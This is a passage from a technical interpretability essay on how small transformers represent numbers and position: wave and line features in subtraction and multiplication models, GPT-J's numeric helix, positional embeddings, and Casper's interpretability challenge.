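Suppose both waves have amplitude 1 and the line, including the constant, has the value L. By my calculation, the coefficient of the product in the ReLU's output is 0.54 when L = 0 and about 0.24 when L is 1 or −1. It is zero when L ≥ 2 or L ≤ −2, because the ReLU then either passes the sum unchanged or outputs zero. The line therefore controls the range of differences over which a neuron produces the wave in x − y.

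This may explain the one test that failed. When Anders applied the real ReLU to his fitted pre-activations, the result explained 95% of the variance in the activations. He then replaced the ReLU with a formula that added half the original waves to a single product term, A₃cos(2πfx + φ₁)cos(2πfy + φ₂), and handled the linear part separately. The loss rose to 2.496 and accuracy fell to 19.79%. Multiplying every A₃ by 2π reduced the loss to 0.091 and restored accuracy to 98.79%.

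He doesn't derive the factor of 2π. A single A₃ averages over problems where the neuron produces a strong product and problems where it produces none, so it could easily be too small where the product matters. That would explain why increasing A₃ helps, but not why a factor of 2π works.

The last step, from the activations to the answer, is also incomplete. The neurons' effects on the number logits have peaks at the same three frequencies, and the periodic neurons he examined have matching input and output frequencies. If a neuron's effect on the logit for answer c is cos(2πfc + φ₃), multiplying it by the product term gives four waves of equal size. One of them is

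cos(2πf(x − y − c) + φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃)

which peaks at the right answer if φ₃ = φ₁ − φ₂. The other three waves would then cancel across neurons with well-spread phases, as the unwanted terms do in modular addition. In Anders's plots for the answers 0, 25, 50 and 75, the logits seem to vary only with the difference, as they should if this happens. He ran out of time to check the phases. A plot of φ₃ against φ₁ − φ₂ would be the counterpart of the phase comparison that Yip and colleagues made for modular addition.

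Anders was about 85% confident that he had found the algorithm and said that he had rushed the steps after the ReLU. That level of confidence seems fair, or even a little high for those steps. The evidence for what drives the neurons is considerably stronger, although it comes from a single trained model.

### Why subtraction uses both

Waves alone could in principle identify any answer from 0 to 99. Suppose the model scores each candidate by adding three equally strong waves at its key frequencies. For a candidate that is wrong by d, the score is

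cos(2π × 0.33d) + cos(2π × 0.39d) + cos(2π × 0.48d)

The neurons' effects on the number logits have a fourth peak, at 0.01 cycles per token, or one cycle over the 100 numbers. Anders links this peak to the linear features. The table shows the result of adding a wave of this frequency at the same strength.

| Candidate is wrong by | Three waves | With the slow wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
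| 1 | −2.24 | −1.25 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 2.44 |
| 21 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| 46 | 2.23 | 1.26 |

The three fast waves easily rule out the number next to the right answer, but they give a fairly high score to the number 46 away from it. The slow wave barely separates neighbours, but it rules out the number 46 away. Adding it roughly doubles the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, from 0.77 to 1.56.

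This may also be why all three key frequencies are high, each putting neighbouring numbers at least 119° apart on its circle. In ordinary subtraction, the linear part already separates distant numbers, which leaves the waves to separate close ones. No frequency has an inherent advantage when adding modulo a prime, because relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. However, three frequencies from one model are not much evidence.

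Neuron 17 raises the logits of small numbers when a and b are both small and close together. Because of the slow wave, it also raises the logits of large numbers, which Anders thought might be an error in what the model had learned. The wave has one cycle over 100 numbers, so its value is almost the same at 0 and 99, and a neuron that uses it to raise the logit of 0 must also raise the logit of 99.

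A line alone would need to be extremely precise to give exact answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a line to the vectors for 0 to 99 in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, with an R² of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers using their positions on the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

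We should expect about that accuracy. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6 per number. Two such errors combine to about 2.2, and a normally distributed error of that size stays within half a unit only 18% of the time. The same calculation applies to subtraction, but Anders's model can still use lines for the sign because a small error can change the sign only when the two numbers are close.

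### The helix in large language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar mix of linear and periodic components in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the vector for a number a as a fixed matrix times nine quantities: a, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, these vectors would trace a helix, so they call the full shape a generalised helix.

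To test it, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the vector at that number's token with the helix fit for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared this with inserting the actual vector, with a fit that had only the waves, and with a polynomial. For GPT-J, the largest increases over all layers were:

| What they inserted | a + b | a − 23 |
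|---|---|---|
| Actual vector | 8.34 | 7.45 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 |
| Waves only | 6.83 | 6.52 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 |

For a − 23, the helix recovers 95% of the effect of the actual vector, and the waves without the line recover 88%. This small gap understates the importance of rough size, because the wave with period 100 completes only one cycle over 0 to 99 and can partly replace the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the sine component of this wave overlaps with the linear component. The subtraction test also used only values of a from 23 upwards, so it never required a negative answer.

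GPT-J's periods are multiples and factors of ten, while the waves in Anders's model repeat about every 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1 numbers. This is probably because GPT-J learned from ordinary text, where multi-token numbers, prices and dates all follow the decimal system. Anders's model receives 57 as a symbol with no digits, so base ten offers no advantage.

The same formula, with added terms in a + b, also describes the inputs to GPT-J's neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the pre-activations of the 4,587 most important neurons with linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. The fits gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real pre-activations. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mostly on the terms in a and b, and later neurons depended mostly on the terms in a + b. A one-layer model can't divide the work this way because it has no earlier MLP to compute an answer that its neurons could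 take as input.

GPT-J's mistakes look like what we would expect from a model that represents short-period waves well but represents a number's overall size poorly. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% are exactly 10 too low and 28% are exactly 10 too high, so the units digit is still right in these cases.

The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b explains less of the model's behaviour, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and Anders's account is weakest at about the same step.

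### Large models that drop the minus sign

Some large language models also default to plus, though probably for a different reason. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained models. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-70B were nearly perfect when a was larger and got less than 5% right when b was larger. Often the only mistake was a missing minus sign. For example, OLMo-2-32B got 14% of the problems with negative answers right, but 97% if the sign is ignored.

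The models seem to encode the answer's sign even when they omit it from their output. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final-layer activations of three models, and the classifiers identified the sign at least 99% of the time. This shows that the sign is available in the final layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seven of the eight models scored above 90% on problems with negative answers, and OLMo-2-32B scored 88%.

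Anders's model must always write a sign, and it nearly always gets it right. Large models learn from text in which positive numbers usually have no sign, so an answer without one looks ordinary. They can also get the size of the difference right after omitting the sign, whereas in Anders's model, heads 0 and 3 depend on the sign token to select which number to read.

### When each digit is a separate token

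A line over the numbers 0 to 99 requires each number to have its own token, but many models split numbers into digits. Of the models Jobanputra and colleagues tested, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 have single tokens only for 0 to 9, while Llama-3 and OLMo-2 have them for 0 to 999. The missing minus sign occurs in both groups, so splitting numbers into digits can't be its only cause.

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied small transformers that read and write one digit at a time. They copied the weights of a trained addition model into a larger model, then trained the larger model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The resulting models have two or three layers and use a different method from Anders's.

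For each pair of digits, the model calculates the difference modulo 10 and whether the column needs to borrow from the one to its left. A borrow can pass through several columns, as in 100000 − 1, so the model sorts each pair into three cases. If the top digit is smaller, the column must borrow. If it is larger, the column doesn't borrow. If the digits are equal, whether the column borrows depends on the columns to the right.

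The same three cases determine the sign. The leftmost pair of unequal digits shows which number is larger, so comparing 3 with 4 is enough to find the sign of 325 − 456. When Quirke and colleagues disrupted this comparison by ablation, the signs of the answers flipped. In this scheme, evidence for a minus sign doesn't grow with b − a, because the first digits are as easy to compare in 400 − 399 as in 900 − 100.

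In both designs, the sign becomes an input to the rest of the calculation. In Anders's model, it changes which number each head reads. In the digit models, some heads attend to the sign and to the "+" or "−" between the two numbers. Quirke and colleagues think other heads output the results for addition, positive subtraction and negative subtraction all at once, and the MLP uses the two symbols to pick one.

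The digit models still need both an exact value and a rough size, but they find them separately in each column. A circle is enough for the difference modulo 10, and the borrows and comparisons give the rough size. Quirke and colleagues ablated whole heads and MLP layers at particular positions, and described the digit calculations as lookups from pairs of digits. They didn't test whether the neurons use waves for the modular part. With ten number tokens, a curve has only five nonzero frequencies, so it would be hard to tell a wave from a lookup table by its spectrum.

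A single layer also works less well when a model has to carry and borrow. A one-layer model with three heads got about 1.3% of five-digit additions wrong, while two-layer models of the same width made no errors in a million test questions. Anders's model doesn't need to borrow because each number is a single token. The digit models also depend much more on position, since a 5 in the tens column and a 5 in the units column have the same token embedding.

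## What do the positional embeddings contribute to a neuron?

A positional embedding can affect an MLP neuron in three ways. It can steer attention, changing which token's weights reach the neuron. It can shift the neuron's threshold by a constant. It can also make the neuron's input vary along the sequence, so that the neuron fires only at some positions. The arithmetic models with one token per number need only the first two, while language models show all three.

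### Steering attention

The score that a head at "=" gives to position i is, up to a scale factor,

(W_Q x_2) · (W_K W_E t_i + W_K p_i)

so it has a token part and a position part. In Anders's subtraction model, the two number tokens in 50 − 50 have the same embedding, so the token part is the same for both. Head 1 still attends to the second number and head 2 to the first, and only the position part can cause that difference. In the addition model, a head's share on a is σ(C[a] − C[b]), which is one half whenever a = b. Position doesn't favour either number there, as we would expect in a task where order doesn't matter.

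The position part of the score has to outweigh the token part to steer attention reliably. Suppose the tokens can change the gap between two scores by up to 5 in either direction. If position adds 10 in favour of b, the share on b never falls below σ(5), or 99.3%. If position adds only 5, attention will split evenly for some pairs of numbers.

Because steering works through W_Q and W_K, a model could depend heavily on word order even if every row of W_in W_pos were flat.

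### Why the direct path can only shift a threshold

On the direct path, position contributes w p_q, where q is the neuron's own position. If the model gives every answer at "=", as the addition model does, this term is constant for each neuron. We could add it to the neuron's bias, remove p_q from the MLP's input, and get the same activations on every sum.

Anders's model, however, outputs the sign at "=" and the difference one step later. A neuron has a single bias, but w p_q differs between these positions, so the neuron can have a different threshold for each output. The current token also changes, from "=" to a sign, so how much of the change in threshold we attribute to position is arbitrary, like the level of any other position term.

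### How a neuron responds to fixed sinusoids

A neuron can respond to position only if the model uses it at many positions, as a language model does. The simplest case is the fixed embedding of Vaswani and colleagues. For a vector with d entries, they set each pair of entries at position i to

sin(ω_m i) and cos(ω_m i), with ω_m = 10000^(−2m/d)

for m from 0 to d/2 − 1. The wavelengths grow by a constant factor from about 6.3 positions to nearly 63,000.

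If the neuron's weights on pair m are s_m and c_m, its position-to-neuron weights on the direct path are

w p_i = Σ_m [s_m sin(ω_m i) + c_m cos(ω_m i)] = Σ_m A_m cos(ω_m i − φ_m)

where A_m = √(s_m² + c_m²), and φ_m is the angle with cosine c_m/A_m and sine s_m/A_m. Training can set the amplitude and phase of each wave, but not its wavelength. The same holds for the weights through a head, since an OV matrix can change s_m and c_m but can't create a new wavelength.

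When a wavelength is much longer than the context, ω_m i stays small. Then sin(ω_m i) is close to ω_m i and cos(ω_m i) is close to 1, so the pair contributes roughly

c_m + s_m ω_m i

which is a straight line. For a sine wave ten times as long as the context, starting from zero, a line explains 99.9% of the variance. If the wave's crest falls in the middle of the context, the result is a hump instead, but its height is only 5% of the wave's amplitude. The original transformer has 256 pairs of entries, and 115 of them have wavelengths above 1,000 positions. In a context of 100 tokens, 45% of the pairs therefore supply little more than lines and constants.

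In a small example with d = 4, the frequencies are ω_0 = 1 and ω_1 = 0.01, which give wavelengths of 6.3 and 628 positions. Suppose the neuron's weights are (0.3, 0.4, 10, −0.5) and the context has ten positions. The fast wave has amplitude 0.5, and the slow wave should be close to the line 0.1i − 0.5.

| Position i | Fast wave | Slow wave | Line 0.1i − 0.5 | Position input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
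| 0 | 0.400 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.469 | −0.400 | −0.400 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 3 | −0.354 | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.553 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 9 | −0.241 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

With no other input, this neuron fires at position 1 and at positions 6 to 9. The slow wave stays within 0.001 of the line, but even with a weight of 10, its slope is only 0.1 per position. Over 628 positions, the same weights would produce a full cycle with an amplitude of about 10, so whether a position feature looks linear depends on the context length.

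### What GPT-2 small learns

GPT-2 small learns its positional embedding, a table of 1,024 vectors with 768 entries each. The architecture doesn't require neighbouring positions to have similar vectors, but the entries with the strongest positional signal vary smoothly with position, in one of two ways. Some rise or fall almost linearly, with slopes of similar size. Others are close to sine waves with a period of 512 positions, half the context length, and their phases are spread almost evenly around the cycle. The first ten or so positions often depart from both patterns.

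A neuron that reads these entries gets approximately

w p_i ≈ mi + c + A cos(2πi/512 + φ)

up to the scale set by layer normalisation. The wave has the same value at positions 100 and 612, so the line is needed to tell the two halves of the context apart. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers combines a line and waves in a similar way.

The model also represents position largely separately from token identity. The 50 or so most positional entries lie almost entirely along the 100 least important directions of the token embedding. Zeroing all but the 60 most positional entries of the positional embedding barely changes the loss. Zeroing the 30 most positional entries of the token embedding slightly lowers the loss. Training could not have made this last change, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embedding and unembedding, and the edit affects only the embedding.

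We can only speculate about why GPT-2 uses one period with many phases instead of many periods. During training, dropout sets random entries of the stream to zero, and layer normalisation then spreads the resulting noise to the other entries. Many redundant copies of two simple shapes may be more robust to this noise than a varied set of waves, but this is a guess without a derivation. Another guess is that the tied matrix explains the drop in loss, because the unembedding uses space that would be better left empty in the embedding.

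The curves are known to help steer attention. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses only the weights to split the scores of GPT-2's first attention layer into token terms, position terms and mixed terms. One position term doesn't depend on the current token and rises almost linearly with the position of the attended token. Another depends on the positions of both the current and attended tokens, and rises and falls like a wave. Together they favour nearby tokens, which helps the model join word fragments such as "Liber" and "tarian". On real text, head 7 behaved much as the position terms predicted, but head 1 did not, so these terms alone don't determine every head's attention.

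### Measuring position by averaging

Beyond the first attention layer, the stream contains positional information that no column of W_pos shows. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measure it by averaging. They write the hidden vector at position t of text c as

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions, pos_t is the mean at position t minus μ, ctx_c is the mean over text c minus μ, and resid_{c,t} is the remainder. At any layer, we can compute these averages for the MLP's input and multiply pos_t by w to get the neuron's average response to position, w pos_t. These responses average to zero over positions because we subtract μ by convention.

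The split and the path expansion count different things as position. In the split, a token that always occurs at the same place counts as position. In the addition model, for example, the embedding of "=" would go entirely into μ and pos_t, although it comes from W_E. The part ctx_c captures properties of a whole text, such as its topic, so most of the information about the individual token at position t falls into the residual.

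Song and Zhong applied the method to four pretrained models. The table gives their results on web text, averaged over layers. "Strength" compares the largest singular value of the positional part with that of the full vectors after subtracting μ. "Overlap" is the cosine similarity between the position and context parts, which would be about 0.1 for random vectors.

| Model | How position enters | Strength | Dimensions | Overlap |
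|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors added to the stream | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vectors added to the stream | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | Distance penalty in attention | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary encoding in attention | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

The positional part is much weaker, but still present, in the models that add no position vectors. Song and Zhong describe position and context as nearly orthogonal across models, but the averages clearly support this only for GPT-2 and BERT.

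*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) argues that absolute position embeddings are not orthogonal to word embeddings, which makes it almost impossible to recover the position component from a mixed vector. This is less of a problem for a neuron in a one-layer model, because we know W_E and W_pos separately and can multiply each by w. The two products add up to the right input whether or not the embeddings are orthogonal.

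The smooth curves may also be specific to language. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer model to add numbers written digit by digit, and its positional part was full of jumps. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for about half of the structure in the similarities between positions, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The model was over 99% accurate on lengths like those in training but under 20% accurate on numbers with fewer than five digits. Song and Zhong suspect the lack of smoothness causes this failure. However, training included no numbers that short, which could explain the failure by itself. Neighbouring places in a sum also often have quite different roles, which may explain the jumps.

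### Neurons tuned to position

If a neuron's position input is large enough compared with its token input, position alone determines when it fires. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded how often each neuron fired at each of T = 2,048 positions on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code, then computed the mutual information between firing and position:

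I = (1/T) Σ_i [f_i ln(f_i/f) + (1 − f_i) ln((1 − f_i)/(1 − f))]

where f_i is the firing frequency at position i and f is the overall frequency. A neuron that always fires in one half of the context and never in the other scores ln 2, or 0.69. They kept neurons that scored above 0.05. That is a low bar, since a neuron that fires 34% of the time in the first half and 66% in the second would pass. The clearest cases are much stronger, with neurons that always or never fire over whole ranges of positions, whatever the text.

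Voita and colleagues found that some neurons switch on and off several times along the context. In the second layer of their smallest model, ten of these neurons have similar patterns, shifted relative to one another, that together cover every position. ReLU neurons can easily produce this arrangement if each receives a strong wave over position and the ten waves have evenly spaced phases, since each neuron fires wherever its wave exceeds its threshold. They recorded only when neurons fired, so they didn't test whether the inputs have this form. Recording activity does avoid one problem with reading weights, which can mislead when position inputs along two paths nearly cancel, as they do in one unit of Anthropic's small language model.

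These oscillating neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. They also took a long time to learn. When Voita and colleagues retrained the smallest model on less data, it had oscillating neurons after 300,000 batches but not after 150,000.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found similar neurons in GPT-2 replications trained from different random seeds, mostly in the first three layers. The paper describes this as potentially surprising, because the positional embedding could supply the same output directly. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that ablating neurons shared across models changes predictions far more than ablating the others, but this result doesn't separate the positional neurons from the other shared ones.

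More recent work shows that GPT-2 does depend on what its first MLP does to position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the tendency of later layers to attend to the first token regardless of its content. They approximated the positional signal after the first MLP as MLP(p_i) + p_i and swapped parts of it between the first two positions:

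| Change | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Give the first position the second one's positional embedding | 1.7% |
| Swap the signals after the MLP has transformed them | 3.5% |
| Swap only the raw positional embeddings at the same point | 55.7% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 56.1% |

The raw embedding matters because it feeds the MLP, while later layers respond to the MLP's output. This gives the first layer's positional processing a clear function, but it doesn't explain why training didn't put the final signal directly in the embedding. The swaps also involve the whole MLP, so they don't show which neurons are responsible. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that other architectures develop the same attention pattern even though each lacks at least one of these components, so the circuit may be specific to models like GPT-2.

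### Rotary encoding

Many newer models add no position vector at all. Rotary position encoding instead rotates each head's queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k

which depends on the distance between the positions. The rotation leaves the residual stream unchanged. In a one-layer model, the path expansion of a neuron's input therefore loses all its position terms, and position affects the neuron only through the attention pattern. This is enough for steering. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) points out that a one-layer model with no position encoding can't distinguish some reordered inputs. Rotary encoding removes this limitation. In "a − b =", for example, a is three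 places back from "=" and b is one place back, so a head can select either by distance.

Responding to absolute position is harder for a neuron. If every token in the sequence is the same, each head copies the same vector from every position. Because the head's attention weights sum to one, its output is the same however it distributes its attention, so the neuron's input is the same at every position.

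A special start token changes this. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens up to position i, counting the start token as position 0. Its share on the start token is 1/(i + 1). If the neuron receives 2 from the start token at full attention, 0 from every other token and −0.25 from everything else, its pre-activation is

2/(i + 1) − 0.25

and it fires only at positions 0 to 6. The signal changes quickly near the start and very little later on, so it can mark a sequence's opening but can't easily separate position 500 from 501.

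*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that suitable weights let a first layer compute absolute position without position encoding, but it doesn't show that training produces those weights. When Voita and colleagues trained a model without position encoding, they found neurons that fire before or after some point in the context, but no oscillating ones. This fits a signal that only decreases with position. The start token also matters in practice. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that adding one fixes severe counting failures in models with rotary encoding or no position encoding, though it helps less outside the training range.

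Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position helps explain attention beyond distance alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, it explained an extra 30% of the variance for the first five positions, 8% for the next seven and under 1% beyond position 100. They trace the effect to the causal mask, which makes the softmax sum more terms at later positions, and to information in the residual stream that varies with position, partly because of the start token. In a one-layer model, the residual stream before attention contains only token embeddings, so a fixed first token is the only positional information it can hold.

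How much each source contributes is uncertain. Ruscio and colleagues put the residual stream's share in Mistral-7B at 12% in one summary, but in another they put it at about half or more in every layer they describe. These figures contradict each other if they measure the same thing. The study also examines attention and doesn't trace the signal into individual neurons.

Encoders have no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole text. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes to predict a token's position from an encoder's hidden vectors. With added position vectors, the probes explained 99% of the variance in the first two layers. With rotary encoding, they explained 10% and 12% in those layers, and at most 32% in any layer.

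## What if a neuron's token weights look irregular?

In a model trained on modular multiplication, a plot of a neuron's token weights looks like noise rather than a line or a few waves, and its spectrum has power at every frequency. The weights may form waves only when the numbers are put in a different order. Or the model may have learned a separate value for each number, in which case there is no formula to find. The plot alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

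### The order that multiplication follows

Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, before the sequence repeats. Each number from 1 to 6 appears once in that cycle, which makes 3 a primitive root of 7. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of 3 that gives it, so the logarithm of 6 is 3.

To multiply 4 by 5, we can add their logarithms, 4 and 5. The sum is 9, or 3 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. This is correct because 20 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Every prime p has a primitive root, so multiplication modulo p is always addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled. Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

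A transformer can learn the new labels easily because its token embedding starts with no order among the numbers. It can then multiply with the same circles that other models use to add, provided its waves run over the logarithms. Here is one such circle modulo 7:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cosine | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
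| Sine | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

If we sort the columns by logarithm, each wave completes one smooth cycle and has a single peak in its spectrum. In numerical order, with an entry of zero for the number 0, the powers are:

| Frequency | Cosine | Sine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 5.95 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 4.43 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.89 | 0.11 | 7 |

The total is perfectly flat for every prime p. By a classical result on Gauss sums, a cosine and sine over the logarithms have a combined power equal to p at each nonzero frequency. A single clean circle therefore produces a flat spectrum when we plot the numbers in the wrong order.

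### A dense spectrum becomes sparse

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one-layer transformers trained to multiply modulo 97, the embedding used all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines, whereas addition models used only a few frequencies.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, repeated the analysis in logarithmic order. The model had the same design as the 2023 addition model and learned to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. It trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs, fitted them within about 500 epochs, and began to get the other pairs right between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen took 3 as the primitive root and measured the same trained model in both orders:

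| Measure | Numerical order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 | 496 |
| Average share of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when one frequency has all the strength. The embedding's result also applies to the token-to-neuron weights, because they can't contain a frequency that W_E lacks.

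The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. These differ in kind from one another because 112 has many factors, unlike the frequencies in addition modulo a prime. Frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1 along the powers of 3, so it distinguishes only squares from non-squares modulo 113. Frequency 8 places the 112 numbers at 14 points on its circle.

Every even frequency gives a number n and its negative, 113 − n, the same value. The model therefore needs frequency 47 to tell 7 from 106, unless it also uses a weaker frequency below Nguyen's threshold. Nguyen reports no ablation, so removing frequency 47 would be a good test of this account. The model should then start to confuse each answer with its negative. The symmetry may also explain the cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw, because even frequencies in logarithmic order become pure cosines in numerical order and odd ones become pure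 sines.

The finding held for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies for each prime. With different random seeds at 113, it held in about 80% of runs, and the paper doesn't describe what the other runs learned. The measurements also don't establish that the models use the Clock method, because sparse embeddings and single-frequency neurons are equally compatible with the Pizza method, and Nguyen doesn't report the tests that distinguish the two.

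Reordering the numbers to find a pattern in the weights predates Nguyen's 2026 paper. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Doshi, He and colleagues trained a network with 500 squaring neurons to multiply modulo 97, and found that its weights became periodic after they sorted the numbers by logarithm. Nguyen nevertheless groups this paper with the studies that looked only in numerical order. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues also sorted by logarithm, working modulo 61. They made a table of how similarly each pair of input numbers drives the hidden neurons. In logarithmic order, the parts of this table that compare the first number with the second became striped, so the similarity depended only on the difference or sum of the two logarithms. Nguyen adds the same result for a ReLU transformer with attention.

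An experiment by Furuta and colleagues also supports the account. They took a model trained on addition and retrained parts of it to multiply. It learned worse when they froze the embedding and trained the rest. When they froze everything except the embedding and unembedding, the attention and MLP from the addition model helped it learn faster, at least with little training data. We would expect this if the two tasks share the machinery for adding angles but place the numbers differently on the circle.

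### How to avoid finding order by searching for it

Reordering can make any row of weights look simple, since sorting tokens by their weights turns even noise into a steadily rising curve. An order is evidence of structure only if it comes from a source other than the row it simplifies or if it simplifies many rows at once. Ordering tokens by their discrete logarithms meets both conditions. Choosing a different primitive root renumbers the frequencies but leaves the spectrum equally sparse, so the analyst has almost no freedom to search for an order that fits.

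*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) compared the logarithmic order with controls in 60 two-layer transformers trained to multiply modulo 59, 97 or 113. The study averaged each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then listed the answers in logarithmic, numerical or random order. The score was the share of neurons with the same strongest frequency, adjusted for chance. In 59 of the 60 networks, the logarithmic order was the first to reach a score of 0.5 and stay there for 500 training steps.

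Some of that lead comes from the method. Untrained networks already score higher in logarithmic order, so their scores don't have to rise as far. When Sivasankar required the same rise from each order's untrained level, the logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime. Some of the structure also shows up in the wrong orders. An artificial layer in which all neurons share one frequency scores 1 in logarithmic order and typically about 0.4 in random orders. A middling score in the wrong order could therefore mean that a better order exists.

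### Casper's challenge

Researchers knew what a multiplication model was supposed to compute, so they knew which order to try. In February 2023, Stephen Casper set a challenge that withheld what the model was supposed to compute, as he recounts in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He thought researchers too often chose tasks that suited their methods. He trained a one-layer transformer to label pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1, and asked others to recover the labelling rule from the network.

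The network has eight attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and no layer normalisation. It takes three tokens as input, the numbers x and y followed by a constant token, and outputs its label at the third. It was trained on half of the 12,769 pairs and labels 98.6% of all the pairs correctly.

The hidden rule takes the whole-number part of x^1.5 modulo 8 and subtracts 5. It then adds 3 if x² < 200√y and subtracts 2 if y² < 600√x. If the total is then below −3 and x + y < 133, it adds 5.5. The label is 0 if the final total is negative and 1 otherwise.

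If we fix x and let y run from 0 to 112, the label changes at most twice. However, the pattern can be completely different for the next x:

| x | Remainder | Label as y increases |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 0 up to 33, then 1 |
| 35 | 7 | always 1 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 up to 41, 1 up to 59, then 0 |
| 37 | 1 | always 0 |
| 38 | 2 | 1 up to 52, 0 up to 60, then 1 |
| 39 | 3 | 1 up to 57, 0 up to 61, then 1 |
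| 40 | 4 | 0 up to 64, then 1 |

Any neuron that helps produce these labels will probably have token weights that jump around as x increases, even if the network works in a simple way.

### Two filters and an AND

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn produced the first solution. Heimersheim posted it in May 2023, under the username StefanHex, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. They first fixed each head's attention pattern at its average over all inputs. The altered network gave the same label as the original on 92.9% of pairs.

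With attention fixed, the residual stream at the third token is a constant plus one vector for x and one for y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called these vectors extended embeddings. To get one, we apply each head's OV matrix to the number's token embedding, scale the result by the head's average attention to the number's position, and sum over heads.

They then looked for the directions in which the stream varies most across inputs. In a plot of the top two, the pairs labelled 1 already sat in one corner, separated from the rest by two straight edges. Each edge corresponds to a direction in the stream, which they named α and β. The network gives label 1 roughly when

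α₁[x] + α₂[y] > θ_α and β₁[x] + β₂[y] > θ_β

where each list holds one value per number and the θs are thresholds. This AND of two filters matches the fixed-attention network on 97.9% of pairs and the original on 91.5%. It needs only four lists of 113 values to describe 12,769 labels. In this account, the MLP does little more than combine the two filters, and the interesting content is in the lists, which look largely irregular. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in a compressed form and filled in the gaps, without learning any equation.

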